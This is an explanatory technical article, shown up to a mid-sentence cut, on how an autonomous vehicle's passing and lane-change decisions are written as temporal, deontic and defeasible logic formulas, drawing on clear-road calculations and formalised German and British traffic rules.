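# Formal specification of what an autonomous vehicle ought to do when passing a slower vehicle

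## What must a car decide when it catches up with a slower vehicle?

An autonomous vehicle that catches up with a slower vehicle on a two-lane road can stay behind it or pass it, and passing means driving for some seconds in the oncoming lane. A formal specification states what the vehicle must, may and must not do in this situation, using a logical language with exact rules of meaning. The work draws on temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how events unfold over time, and on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Engineers want such specifications because a computer can check a car's behaviour against them, which is hard to do with the prose of a traffic code.

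Engineers call the automated car whose behaviour they are specifying the ego vehicle, or ego. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) describes the simplest form of the passing case. An ego behind a slower car either stays in its lane or moves into the opposite lane and risks a head-on collision. If it moves out, it must then return to its original lane.

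A lane change on a motorway takes much the same steering but is a different problem, because all the traffic runs the same way. The danger comes from a faster car approaching from behind on the left or one in the blind spot. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) treats overtaking on a one-way road with two lanes, where the ego pulls out, passes and merges back, and should spend little time in the overtaking lane. Costescu (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic*, points out that the ego is under no critical pressure to return to its first lane on a motorway. Faster vehicles behind may press it to move over, but it can usually stay out. On a two-lane road (from here on, a road with one lane in each direction), oncoming traffic can change the situation at any moment, so the ego must check before it pulls out and monitor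 continuously until it is back in its lane.

Costescu lists several conditions to check before passing. The law must allow passing at that spot, which excludes, for example, roads with a continuous centre line. The vehicles ahead and behind must not be starting to overtake. There must be enough distance to the traffic in front and behind, and the ego vehicle must be able to see that the opposite lane is empty over the whole length of the manoeuvre. Costescu's paper works out the distances between vehicles going the same way but leaves oncoming traffic to later work, although oncoming traffic is what distinguishes a two-way road.

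### How much clear road a pass takes

Suppose the ego drives at a constant 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the slower car at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If a safe gap is 20 m both before and after the pass, and each car is 5 m long, the ego has to gain 50 m on the slower car. It gains 5 m every second, so the pass takes 10 s, and in that time the ego covers 200 m. An oncoming car at 20 m/s covers another 200 m. The ego therefore needs 400 m of clear road when it pulls out, and with exactly 400 m it would meet the oncoming car just as it got back into its lane.

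In general, if G is the ground to gain and the ego, the slower car and the oncoming car drive at speeds v_E, v_S and v_O, the clear road needed is

D = (v_E + v_O) × G / (v_E − v_S).

The time a pass takes is inversely proportional to the difference between the two cars' speeds, so small changes in that difference matter a great deal. As the difference shrinks, passing requires more clear road and saves less time. If the slower car drives at 18 m/s instead of 15 m/s, an ego driving at 20 m/s gains only 2 m each second. The pass then takes 25 s, the ego and an oncoming car each cover 500 m, and the clear road needed rises from 400 m to 1,000 m. Over the next 10 km, an ego stuck behind the 15 m/s car loses about 167 s compared with driving at 20 m/s, while one stuck behind the 18 m/s car loses about 56 s.

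Constant speed describes what Costescu calls a flying overtaking, in which the car arrives at cruising speed and goes straight past. Often the car will first have slowed down to wait for a gap, and it then needs more time and road to pass. If it accelerates from 15 m/s to 20 m/s at 1 m/s², gaining the same 50 m on the slower vehicle takes 12.5 s, and the clear road needed grows to about 490 m.

None of these figures includes a margin. *You Shall Not Pass* (Bauske and Fleig, 2025) presents a warning system for human drivers on country roads and requires 1.5 s of separation from the oncoming car at the end of the pass. At a closing speed of 40 m/s that adds 60 m, so the 400 m becomes 460 m. The paper also includes a point of no return, when the centres of the two cars are level. Before it, the overtaking car can still brake and drop back; after it, the car has to finish the pass. In the constant-speed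 example, the ego has 25 m left to gain when the cars are level, which takes 5 s and, with the margin, 260 m of clear road. So the ego must decide whether to begin and then, for about five seconds, whether to carry on. It can drop back only if the gap behind the slower car is still open.

Road engineers have calculated this distance for decades, and their results are a useful check. University of Idaho's *Passing Sight Distance*, a teaching page, reproduces American field values from 1994. At an average passing speed of 70 km/h, drivers spent 10.0 s and 195 m in the opposing lane, almost exactly as in the example. The total was 445 m, which also includes 65 m for reacting and accelerating and 55 m of clearance, but counts the oncoming car's travel only for the last two thirds of the time in the opposing lane. *CD 109* (2022), a British standard for road geometry, gives a sight distance of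 410 m for an overtaking section with a design speed of 70 km/h and 580 m at 100 km/h. TxDOT's *4.11.3 Passing Sight Distance* gives a much lower minimum for Texas, 700 ft (213 m) at 45 mph (about 72 km/h), assuming that the driver can break off the pass, that the speed difference is 12 mph and that 1 s of clearance is enough. *Passing Sight Distance on Rural Two-Lane Highways* (2026), a review of American practice that has not yet been peer reviewed, questions whether the current minimum distances are adequate and recommends exceeding them. Official figures for nearly the same speed differ by a factor of about two, so putting "enough clear road" into a formula calls for caution.

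The ego also has to know that the road is clear. Bauske and Fleig put the range of current car sensors at about 250 m at best, while overtaking can require up to 900 m. In 2025 they knew of no commercial system that helps with overtaking on rural roads, though several do on motorways. Their own assistant assumes that a car is always coming instead of looking for one. It estimates that car's speed from the speed limit, then compares the sight distance needed with the sight distance that a 3D map predicts for that point on the road. For a limit of 70 km/h, their formula gives the oncoming car a speed of about 28.5 m/s, which would increase the 400 m in the example to 485 m. When the warning disappears, the driver knows only that the view is long enough, and still has to check for oncoming traffic. A phrase like "the opposite lane is clear" combines both conditions, and a specification that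 uses it depends on some other part of the car to assess both correctly.

### Planner and controller

One part of the software makes the decision and others carry it out. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes an architecture in which a behaviour planner picks a manoeuvre, such as "change lane to the left", and a motion planner below it computes the exact path and speeds. A controller then turns the steering wheel and works the pedals to follow that path. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas address only the choice of manoeuvre. Their logic contains propositions such as "the car changes lanes" but no equations of motion, because they want their conclusions to hold whatever the car's dynamics.

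With this division, a planner that considers only manoeuvres can order a pass that the car cannot physically complete. To avoid this, Costa, Cerrito and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving*, merge the choice of manoeuvre with the computation of the path and keep only the controller separate. Their planner has a 35 s horizon and replans every 5 s, while their controller has a 2 s horizon and acts every 0.2 s. They tested the system in one simulated scene on a two-way suburban road, with a slow car ahead and two cars coming the other way. For each of these cars, the planner computes every position that the car could reach, given limits on its speed and acceleration, and keeps the autonomous vehicle out of all those positions.

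At first no passing path met that test, so the ego slowed to 8.6 m/s and followed. About 30 s into the run, a path became feasible even in the worst case, and the ego took it and was back in its lane by 55 s. No component issued a "pass" command. The manoeuvre resulted from an optimisation that penalises, among other things, deviation from the desired speed and distance from the right-hand lane, with weights that the designers chose. This is a single simulation, but it shows that a specification of passing cannot always refer to a discrete command, and may have to refer to where the car is and when.

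### What a formal specification does

A formal specification is a statement in a language whose grammar and meaning are exact enough to determine whether the statement holds for any given course of events. "The autonomous vehicle is never in the opposite lane while an oncoming car is within 100 m of it" qualifies once someone has defined how to measure the distance, though it may not be a good rule. "Pass only when it is safe" is too vague to qualify. Formal specifications have three main uses.

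- **Checking a drive.** A program takes a recorded or planned trajectory and tests whether it satisfies the formula. Manas and colleagues describe monitors that do this while the car is moving and reject a plan, or call in a safety supervisor, when they find a violation. Some temporal logics also yield a number for how narrowly the car kept or broke the rule.
- **Constraining a planner.** Here the specification acts before the car does. In a system by Han and colleagues that the survey discusses, the software detects a no-passing zone and then removes overtaking from the list of manoeuvres the planner may choose. A rule that engineers can write as an inequality, such as a minimum distance, can go directly into the computation of the path.
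- **Proving a property of a design.** A check of one drive covers that drive. A proof covers every course of events that a model of the car and its surroundings allows, either through a mathematical derivation or through model checking, in which an algorithm examines the model's possible behaviour exhaustively.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extend model checking with an algorithm that determines whether a design has a given obligation in the first place. They want engineers to settle this early, since a controller that meets the wrong obligations is useless. All such proofs depend on the model's assumptions. If the model caps oncoming cars at 25 m/s, the proof does not cover a driver who comes round the bend at 35 m/s.

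### The language of time and the language of duty

Most of these specifications use temporal logic. In its simplest form, linear temporal logic, a drive is a sequence of moments, and a formula is true or false at each of them. Four operators do most of the work, where p and q stand for plain statements about a single moment:

- *Always*, written □p: p holds now and at every later moment. □¬collision means that the ego never collides (¬ is "not").
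- *Eventually*, written ◇p: p holds now or at some later moment. ◇own-lane means that the ego is in its own lane sooner or later.
- *Next*, written Xp: p holds at the following time step. X signal means that the ego is signalling one step from now.
- *Until*, written p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that. behind U clear means that the ego stays behind the slower car until the opposite lane is clear.

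The combined formula □(opposite-lane → ◇own-lane) means that whenever the ego is in the opposite lane, it eventually returns to its own. This is too weak as a safety rule because "eventually" has no deadline, so a car that spends a minute in the opposite lane before returning still satisfies it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use a bounded version, ◇[0:t], which means "within t time steps". They build it from the "next" operator, so ◇[0:t]p means that p holds now or at one of the next t steps.

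As defined above, behind U clear is false if the opposite lane never clears, so an ego that waits behind a tractor forever because oncoming traffic never stops violates it. The usual fix is a weaker "until" that also accepts waiting forever. In formalisation, it is very common for the obvious formula to differ from the intended rule in a situation that nobody had in mind when writing it.

The temporal operators describe what happens, and deontic logic adds operators for what ought to happen. An obligation is something the ego must bring about or maintain, such as not running into the car in front. A permission is something it can do without doing wrong. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of driving on the shoulder when the car ahead brakes suddenly. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, such as changing lanes recklessly.

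A designer can write the duty to stay behind, or the permission to pass, as an explicit rule, or derive it from people's preferences. An explicit rule is a reactive implication of the form "if this situation holds, do that", such as "if there is oncoming traffic within so many metres, stay behind". Much of the work on formalised traffic law takes this form. To derive the obligation instead, the designer ranks possible futures, for instance placing every future in which the ego waits above every future in which it risks a head-on collision, and uses the logic to work out what the ego ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas favour derivation, and object that a human designer has to build in each explicit rule. But a human also has to supply the ranking, which seems difficult too, because in the example of the two cars at 15 and 18 m/s, a change of a few metres per second affects both the danger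 of passing and the disadvantage of waiting.

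## How are overtaking and lane-change rules written as if-then formulas?

Most explicit driving rules start as a sentence in a statute. Section 5(4) of the German road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrsordnung (StVO), places three duties on a driver who overtakes. When the driver moves to the left lane, "no following road user shall be endangered". The driver must also return to the right lane "as soon as possible" and must not obstruct the slower vehicle. In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues translated these duties into temporal logic in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

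They divide the translation into two tasks. Codification means writing the logical structure of a rule as a formula, while leaving legal terms such as "overtaking" undefined. Concretisation means defining those terms through quantities a car can record, such as position, speed and acceleration. They regard concretisation as harder, because statutes never specify how many metres make a distance safe.

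### Codification: three duties, three formulas

The team began with a legal analysis, since courts do not always give a word its everyday meaning. In German case law, a driver who pulls out does not "endanger" a faster car behind merely by making it slow down, provided that it can do so safely and without a collision. On the way back to the right lane, the driver must leave enough room for the overtaken car to stop if the ego brakes in an emergency. The law gives no fixed figure for this, because it depends on the speeds and the road surface. The team therefore interprets both "endangered" and "obstructed" as a matter of safe distance to the vehicle behind, and arrives at three formulas:

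- **Pulling out:** □(begin-overtaking → safe-distance-behind)
- **Returning:** □(merging ↔ safe-to-return)
- **Not obstructing:** □(finish-overtaking → safe-distance-behind)

The double arrow means "if and only if". Read from left to right, the formula allows the ego vehicle to merge only when the gap is large enough. Read from right to left, it requires the ego vehicle to merge whenever the gap is large enough, which expresses "as soon as possible".

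All three formulas describe what always happens and contain no operator for duty. Rizaldi and Althoff had considered deontic logic in a 2015 forerunner, *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, but decided against it. They wanted a specification to test vehicles against, and thought deontic logic was better suited to deducing one legal statement from others.

### Concretisation: from "overtaking" to metres

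Rizaldi and colleagues define overtaking through four moments. At t₁ the ego vehicle first touches the line between the lanes, and at t₂ it is completely in the left lane. At t₃ it touches the line again on its way back, and at t₄ it is completely back in its original lane. "Begin-overtaking" is true from t₁ to t₂, "merging" at t₃, and "finish-overtaking" from t₃ to t₄.

To find these moments in recorded data, a program treats the ego as a rectangle and each lane as a strip between two boundary lines. At every time step, it computes whether the rectangle lies inside a lane or across a boundary. This turns a list of positions and speeds into a trace, a record of which propositions are true at each time step. A monitor can then evaluate the temporal formulas on the trace.

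For safe distance, the team assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can and that the car behind does the same after a reaction time δ. In the basic case the required gap is the stopping distance of the rear car minus that of the front car:

d = v_R·δ + v_R²/(2b_R) − v_F²/(2b_F),

where v is speed, b is maximum braking, and R and F stand for rear and front. If the rear car has the stronger brakes, this can be too short, because the two cars might touch while both are still moving even though their stopping points are in the right order. The full analysis distinguishes five cases and combines them in one checking procedure.

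### What Isabelle proved, and a test on one drive

Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the lane detection correctly identifies when a car pulls out. They also proved that the safe-distance checker is sound and complete, meaning it returns "safe" exactly when the two cars, braking as assumed, never touch. They then used Isabelle to generate executable code from the verified definitions. In the test run, the code used floating-point numbers instead of exact real numbers, so the proofs do not cover rounding errors. No theorem can establish that the formula interprets "endangered" correctly, because that is a legal judgement.

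The rules were tested on a single simulated drive produced by an existing motion controller. The ego starts at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), 19 m behind a car travelling at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). Another car, 25 m behind the ego in the left lane, also drives at 16.7 m/s. Every car is 4.8 m long, has a reaction time of 1 s and brakes at up to 8 m/s². The ego touches the lane line at 0.8 s, starts to return at 7.3 s and is back in its lane at 8.4 s.

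The drive satisfied the rules on pulling out and on not obstructing but broke the rule on returning. A short calculation suggests why, assuming the ego kept its initial speed, which the paper does not state. When the ego pulls out, it and the car behind have equal speeds and equal brakes, so their braking distances cancel and the required gap is the 16.7 m driven during the reaction time. The actual gap is about 20 m. When the ego returns, the overtaken car needs 18.8 m to stop, including its reaction distance, and the faster ego needs 17.4 m, so the required gap is only 1.4 m. The ego is that far ahead at about 4.5 s, and the formula requires it to merge from then on. The controller waited until 7.3 s, when the ego was about 17 m ahead.

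Cutting in with 1.4 m to spare is hardly what the law intends, and according to the team's own legal analysis, a returning driver must not force others to brake. They showed that the drive does satisfy a weaker rule, □(merging → safe-to-return), which no longer requires the ego vehicle to return at all. They note that a logic with real-time bounds could instead give the ego vehicle a certain time to comply.

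### Testing the rules on recorded traffic

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) give a procedure for codifying traffic rules on roads with separate carriageways. They split each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. They add the negation of every exception to the premise and write the result as □(premise → conclusion).

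Esterle and colleagues also changed the meaning of "overtaking". A German court ruled in 1968 that passing a vehicle counts as overtaking, with or without a lane change. They therefore describe overtaking as a sequence in which the ego vehicle is first behind the other vehicle, then beside it and then in front of it. This more concrete definition changes which drivers a rule covers.

The StVO also allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used it for cars because they had no other figure. In the 25 s pass from the previous section, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and the car it passes at 18 m/s. The difference is only 7.2 km/h, so the pass breaks this rule. With a difference of exactly 10 km/h, the same pass still takes 18 s.

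The rules were tested on recordings of human drivers merging in Germany and China, taken from the INTERACTION dataset. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and about 4% in China. About 1% of vehicles in the German scene and more than 2% in the Chinese scene broke the rule on merging alternately where a lane ends.

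Also in 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized a broader set of rules for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They extracted the rules from statutes and court decisions, restated them precisely in plain language so that lawyers could check them, defined the predicates, and combined these into formulas. The formulas are in metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to operators such as "always" and "eventually". The team evaluated them on more than 2,500 vehicle trajectories, nearly all from highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones.

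| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the flow of traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
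| All of these together | 36.56% |

Maierhofer and colleagues found that 37% of vehicles broke the safe-distance rule at least once. The 8% that Esterle and colleagues found in Germany is the share of time the rule was broken, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

The two studies also use different distances. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 s, suitable for an automated car, and braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for other vehicles. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), this gives a safe distance of 11 m. A reaction time of 1 s, as in the other two studies, gives 30 m if both cars brake equally well. A compliance rate therefore depends on both the drivers and the chosen parameters. Esterle and colleagues used compliance rates to find mistakes in formalised rules, since a formula that nearly everyone breaks is probably wrong.

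### "Always, if overtaking, then eventually returned"

Formalisation tends to drop the duty to return to the original lane. Esterle and colleagues relaxed it to "do not return before it is safe", because the duty to keep right has many exceptions. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) formalises a Chinese rule that an overtaking driver must signal and return to the original lane once there is a safe gap. The formula requires that an ego vehicle crossing to the right has signalled for at least 3 s and has a safe gap, so an ego vehicle that never crosses back also complies.

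An obvious way to keep the duty is the formula

□(overtaking → ◇returned),

which has the same structure as □(opposite-lane → ◇own-lane) in the previous section. It has two weaknesses.

An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so a car that never overtakes satisfies the formula at every moment. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The result is correct, since an ego vehicle that stays behind a tractor has no need to return, but it is misleading as evidence of good driving. For example, the emergency-lane rule scores 100% in the table because congestion never arose in the recordings, so the rule never applied. The rule against turning round also scores 100%, but it applies at all times and every vehicle complied.

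Esterle and colleagues deal with this by measuring violations both as a share of the whole recording and as a share of the time in which the premise is true. Lane changes take up so little of a recording that violations of the rear-distance rule are close to zero in the first figure, while the second shows that one lane change in four is too close. A test engineer can also require that at least one test drive satisfies ◇overtaking. Adding ◇overtaking to the car's own specification would be a mistake, because the car would then have to overtake on every trip.

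A definition can also make a rule vacuous. The detector of Rizaldi and colleagues discards an event if it finds that a car has pulled out but never finds its return. So a car that cuts in front of a faster one and then stays in the left lane has not overtaken by this definition, and the rule on pulling out does not apply to it.

**The formula has no deadline.** This makes the rule too weak, as the previous section noted, and also impossible to test. Even if a recording ends with the ego vehicle ten minutes into the opposite lane, the vehicle might still return later, so no recorded drive can refute the formula.

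A monitor therefore needs a convention for the end of a recording. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, extend a finite trace by repeating its last state forever. When an "eventually" has no time interval, Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate it up to the end of the trace. Under both conventions, an ego vehicle satisfies the rule even if it takes ten minutes to return, but violates it if the recording stops in the middle of a normal pass.

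The repair is the bounded "eventually" from the previous section, here measured in seconds. Let "out" mean that some part of the ego is in the opposite lane:

□(out → ◇[0,T] □[0,s] ¬out).

Whenever the ego vehicle is out of its lane, it must return within T seconds and then stay there for at least s seconds. Since this also applies at the first moment out, no excursion can last longer than T. The condition on s prevents the ego from returning for an instant and pulling out again. If T is 12 s, a recording in which the ego stays out for 15 s violates the formula. If the recording ends 5 s after the ego pulls out, a monitor should report the result as undecided. A car that never overtakes complies, as it should.

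With the deadline T set to 12 s, the rule permits the 10 s pass from the earlier example and forbids the 25 s one. But a pass can meet the deadline and still be dangerous. A 10 s pass that needs 400 m of clear road would satisfy the rule even if an oncoming car was only 300 m away at the start. Preventing this requires a separate rule on pulling out, with the length of clear road in its conclusion.

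The deadline can also conflict with the rule on safe gaps. If the slower car has sped up and the gap in front of it is too small when the 12 s run out, the deadline requires the ego to return and the gap rule forbids it. Both formulas begin with "always", so they don't specify which rule takes priority.

A second deadline comes closer to "as soon as possible", because the clock starts when returning becomes safe:

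□((out ∧ safe-to-return) → ◇[0,d] (¬out ∨ ¬safe-to-return)).

This version of the rule requires that, within d seconds of a safe gap opening, either the ego is back in its lane or the gap has closed again. In the simulated drive of Rizaldi and colleagues, by the estimate above, the gap opened at 4.5 s and the ego was back at 8.4 s, so the drive would satisfy the rule with a limit of 4 s. This version never requires the ego to enter a gap that has closed, but it lets the ego stay out indefinitely if no gap opens, so a specification would need both deadlines.

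Maierhofer and colleagues already use this kind of deadline for cut-ins. If another car cuts in and leaves less than the safe distance, the ego vehicle has 3 s from the start of the cut-in to restore it.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues treat the German motorway studies as leading examples of the approach, and note that encoding an entire traffic code is so laborious that researchers usually start with a subset. After its motorway work, the Munich group turned to intersections. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Recent work mostly tries to make codifying the rules less laborious or to apply them to the future instead of the past.

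Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, use a language model to formalize twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. One rule prohibits drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with such a line. The model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions. It then describes the road scene implicit in the rule, such as two lanes with traffic in opposite directions. Finally, it writes the rule in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The Prolog rule prohibits overtaking if both vehicles are in the same lane, the neighbouring lane is an oncoming lane, a solid white line separates the two lanes, and the driver uses the neighbouring lane to overtake.

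With this staged prompt, GPT-4.1 formalised 15 of the 20 rules correctly. With a simpler prompt and 19 worked examples, it formalised 12 correctly, or 11 when the input was in a simplified, more regular English. The sample is small and newer models were already available, so these figures are weak evidence of the best a language model could do in 2026. But with errors in a quarter of the rules, a person still has to check each one. Concretisation also remains to be done, because the Prolog rule relies on another part of the car to recognise a solid white line.

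Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026), in *MakSafe*, apply rules to forecasts. Their program starts from the present scene, builds a tree with a branch for each choice the ego could make, and gives a verdict for each branch. It avoids checking only at fixed time steps, which can miss events between steps. In their example, the ego drives at 5 m/s towards a fork, with a car 5.5 m ahead on each side. The rule requires a time to collision of more than 2 s. The car on the left also drives at 5 m/s, so the ego never catches up and the left branch is safe. The car on the right drives at 2 m/s, so the ego would hit it after 1.8 s, and that branch breaks the rule.

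A planner deciding whether to pass needs separate verdicts like these for staying in lane and pulling out. The program can also handle oncoming vehicles, but its verdicts hold only if every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration, as the program assumes. The 2 s limit is also far too short for a pass on a two-lane road, since two cars approaching each other, each at 20 m/s, together cover only 80 m in that time.

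### What explicit rules do well and what they cost

An explicit rule is easy to trace back to the law. Maierhofer and colleagues list the relevant paragraph of the StVO or the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic beside each formula. If a car breaks a rule, an engineer can find the formula, its plain-language version and its legal source, and a lawyer can dispute any of the three.

With explicit rules, a car can also check its plans while driving. In a system by Liu and colleagues, a neural network proposes a trajectory, and the car tests it against the formula before following it. If the trajectory would break the law, a simpler planner replaces it with a lawful one. When the law changes, engineers can rewrite the formula without retraining the network. The team demonstrated this in a simulator with an overtaking case and a lane temporarily reserved for the Beijing Winter Olympics.

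A single check is fast. Labzhaniia and colleagues report well under a millisecond per rule, and Esterle and colleagues needed about 22 ms per surrounding vehicle in 2019 with a general-purpose model checker. The number of possible plans is the greater difficulty. In one of the 2019 scenes, with one other vehicle and a pedestrian crossing, their program found 75,441 candidate manoeuvres within 4 s, 35,531 of which satisfied the rules. Checking all 75,441 at 24 ms each would take half an hour, so a planner has to rank the candidates by an objective function and check only the best few.

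A planner that replans repeatedly can break a rule about a sequence of actions without detecting the violation. Esterle and colleagues observe that a planner might reject a complete overtake on the right but still choose to move into the right lane. When it replans a few seconds later, passing the other car may also look lawful. They suggest including past states in the check.

The main drawback of if-then formulas is that someone must anticipate every situation and add a guard for it, meaning a condition in the premise or conclusion. The motorway rules, for example, have no guard for oncoming traffic. Rizaldi and Althoff chose motorways partly because they have no oncoming traffic, and Maierhofer and colleagues assume that a barrier separates the two directions. On a two-lane road, an ego vehicle that pulls out 100 m in front of an oncoming truck therefore satisfies □(begin-overtaking →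 safe-distance-behind) as long as the road behind it is clear.

Breaking off a pass causes the opposite problem. Suppose the ego pulls out, sees an oncoming car, brakes and drops back behind the slower vehicle. The detector of Rizaldi and colleagues checks only which lane the ego occupies, so it counts this as overtaking. But "safe-to-return" is false as long as the ego is behind the slower vehicle, so by these definitions the ego breaks even the weakened rule on returning, although dropping back was right. The 2015 definition did not have this problem, because it counted a manoeuvre as overtaking only if the other vehicle ended up behind the ego. A guard for abandoned passes would take one more proposition, but it was unnecessary on the motorway, where a car that has pulled out can stay in the left lane.

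## How do formal rules handle exceptions and vague words?

The guards missing from the motorway formulas correspond to what lawyers call exceptions, and ordinary traffic law has many. For example, Rule 129 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Great Britain, applies where a double white line runs down the middle of the road and the line nearer to the driver is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle that line unless it is safe and they need to enter a side road or a property. They may also cross it if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle going at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. An ego vehicle that crosses the line enters the oncoming lane.

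This is the wording in the Code's chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* as of March 2026. The Code's change log, *Updates*, lists no amendment to Rule 129 since July 2019.

One purpose of double white lines, according to the official guide *Road markings*, is to prevent overtaking where visibility is restricted. The formula for clear road in the first section may explain why slow vehicles get an exception. Suppose the ego and an oncoming car both drive at 20 m/s and the ego has to gain 50 m. The ego needs about 122 m of clear road to pass a cyclist at 8 mph (3.6 m/s), but about 227 m to pass a car at 25 mph (11.2 m/s). It can therefore have enough visibility to pass the cyclist but not the car.

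*The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* is the binding legal text, and it has eight exceptions, more than Rule 129 of the Highway Code includes. Drivers may also cross the line to avoid an accident, to follow a police officer's directions, or because of circumstances outside their control. A 2020 amendment added electric scooters taking part in official trials, but only in England. An engineer who worked from the Highway Code alone would therefore forbid the vehicle to cross the line to avoid an accident, although the law allows it.

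### Why a plain implication needs every exception in its condition

As a reactive implication, the basic prohibition is

□(solid-line → ¬cross).

An ego that follows this formula never passes a parked van on such a road. Adding a second formula that permits crossing in that case doesn't help, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new formulas never remove a conclusion that already followed from the old ones. The ego would have a prohibition and a permission for the same act, with nothing to choose between them. The exceptions have to go into the condition of the first formula:

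□((solid-line ∧ ¬(necessary ∧ clear ∧ (stationary ∨ (listed ∧ slow)))) → ¬cross).

Here "listed" means that the vehicle ahead is a cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle, and "slow" means 10 mph or less. The formula gives the right result for these cases, but it is hard to read and still leaves out side roads, accidents, police directions and circumstances outside the driver's control. To add the scooters, an engineer would have to change a condition that also applies to cyclists and parked vans, which could make the formula give wrong results for them.

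An exception in one rule can also apply to another. Rule 165 forbids overtaking if it would mean crossing the solid line, and adds "but see Rule 129". An engineer who writes both rules as plain implications has to copy the same guard into both formulas and remember to update both when the law changes.

### How defeasible deontic logic reaches a conclusion

Defeasible logic keeps a rule and its exceptions apart and records which of them prevails. "Defeasible" means open to defeat. A set of such rules, called a defeasible theory, has five parts, as *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) sets out:

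- *Facts* describe the situation, for example that the line is solid and that the vehicle ahead is a bicycle.
- *Strict rules*, written with →, have no exceptions. Queensland's road rules define "vehicle" to include a bicycle, which gives bicycle → vehicle.
- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, hold unless something defeats them. An example is measured-10-or-less ⇒ slow: if the sensors measure 10 mph or less, the vehicle ahead counts as slow.
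- *Defeaters*, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but never establish one. With poor-reading ⇝ ¬slow, an unreliable speed reading prevents the conclusion that the cyclist is slow, without showing that the cyclist is fast.
- The *superiority relation*, written >, ranks pairs of rules. As *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* explains, r₁ > r₂ means that r₁ overrules r₂ if both apply.

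*Representation results for defeasible logic* adds that a theory is well-formed only if its superiority relation holds only between rules with opposite conclusions and has no cycles.

The deontic version adds the operators [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition and [P] for permission. Permission to cross means there is no obligation not to cross. [F]cross and [P]cross are therefore opposites, and a rule for one attacks a rule for the other.

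To find out whether a conclusion q holds, a reasoning program proceeds as follows:

1. If q follows from facts and strict rules alone, it holds. If the opposite of q follows in this way, q fails.
2. Otherwise the program looks for a strict or defeasible rule that supports q and whose premises all hold. If it finds none, q fails.
3. It then collects every rule against q, including defeaters, and discards those with a premise that it cannot establish.
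4. For each remaining attacker, it looks for an applicable strict or defeasible rule that supports q and is superior to the attacker. If every attacker is beaten, q holds, and a single unbeaten attacker blocks it.

This logic is sceptical, meaning that if two applicable rules conflict and neither is superior, the program draws neither conclusion. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, prefer a credulous approach, which accepts a conclusion if it follows from at least one consistent way of applying the rules. They argue that sceptical reasoning excludes viable obligations too early. But for a car at a solid line, a credulous logic could support both crossing and not crossing, so the planner would still need a way to choose.

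*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) distinguishes strong permission, which comes from an explicit rule, from weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition. If an engineer forgets to state which of two conflicting rules is superior, the program derives no prohibition, and a planner that accepts weak permissions would cross the line. A planner for this road should therefore require a strong permission before crossing.

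### A cyclist at 8 mph and a car at 25 mph

The part of Rule 129 that concerns passing needs one general rule and several exceptions, two of which are shown here:

- w: solid-line ⇒ [F]cross
- e₁: stationary ∧ necessary ∧ clear ⇒ [P]cross
- e₂: cycle ∧ slow ∧ necessary ∧ clear ⇒ [P]cross
- e₁ > w and e₂ > w

Horses and maintenance vehicles would each get a rule like e₂.

Suppose first that the ego catches up with a cyclist riding at 8 mph, the road is clear and passing is necessary. The sensors measure a speed below 10 mph and the reading is good, so the program derives "slow". All the premises of e₂ hold, which supports [P]cross. The line is solid, so w also applies and attacks that conclusion. But e₂ is superior to w, and no other rule attacks [P]cross, so the ego may cross. It is not obliged to, because e₂ yields only a permission.

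If a car at 25 mph takes the cyclist's place and everything else stays the same, rule w still supports [F]cross. e₁ does not apply because the car is moving, and e₂ does not apply because it is not a cycle. Nothing attacks the prohibition, so the ego vehicle must stay behind.

The same rules settle some nearby cases, assuming each time that passing is necessary:

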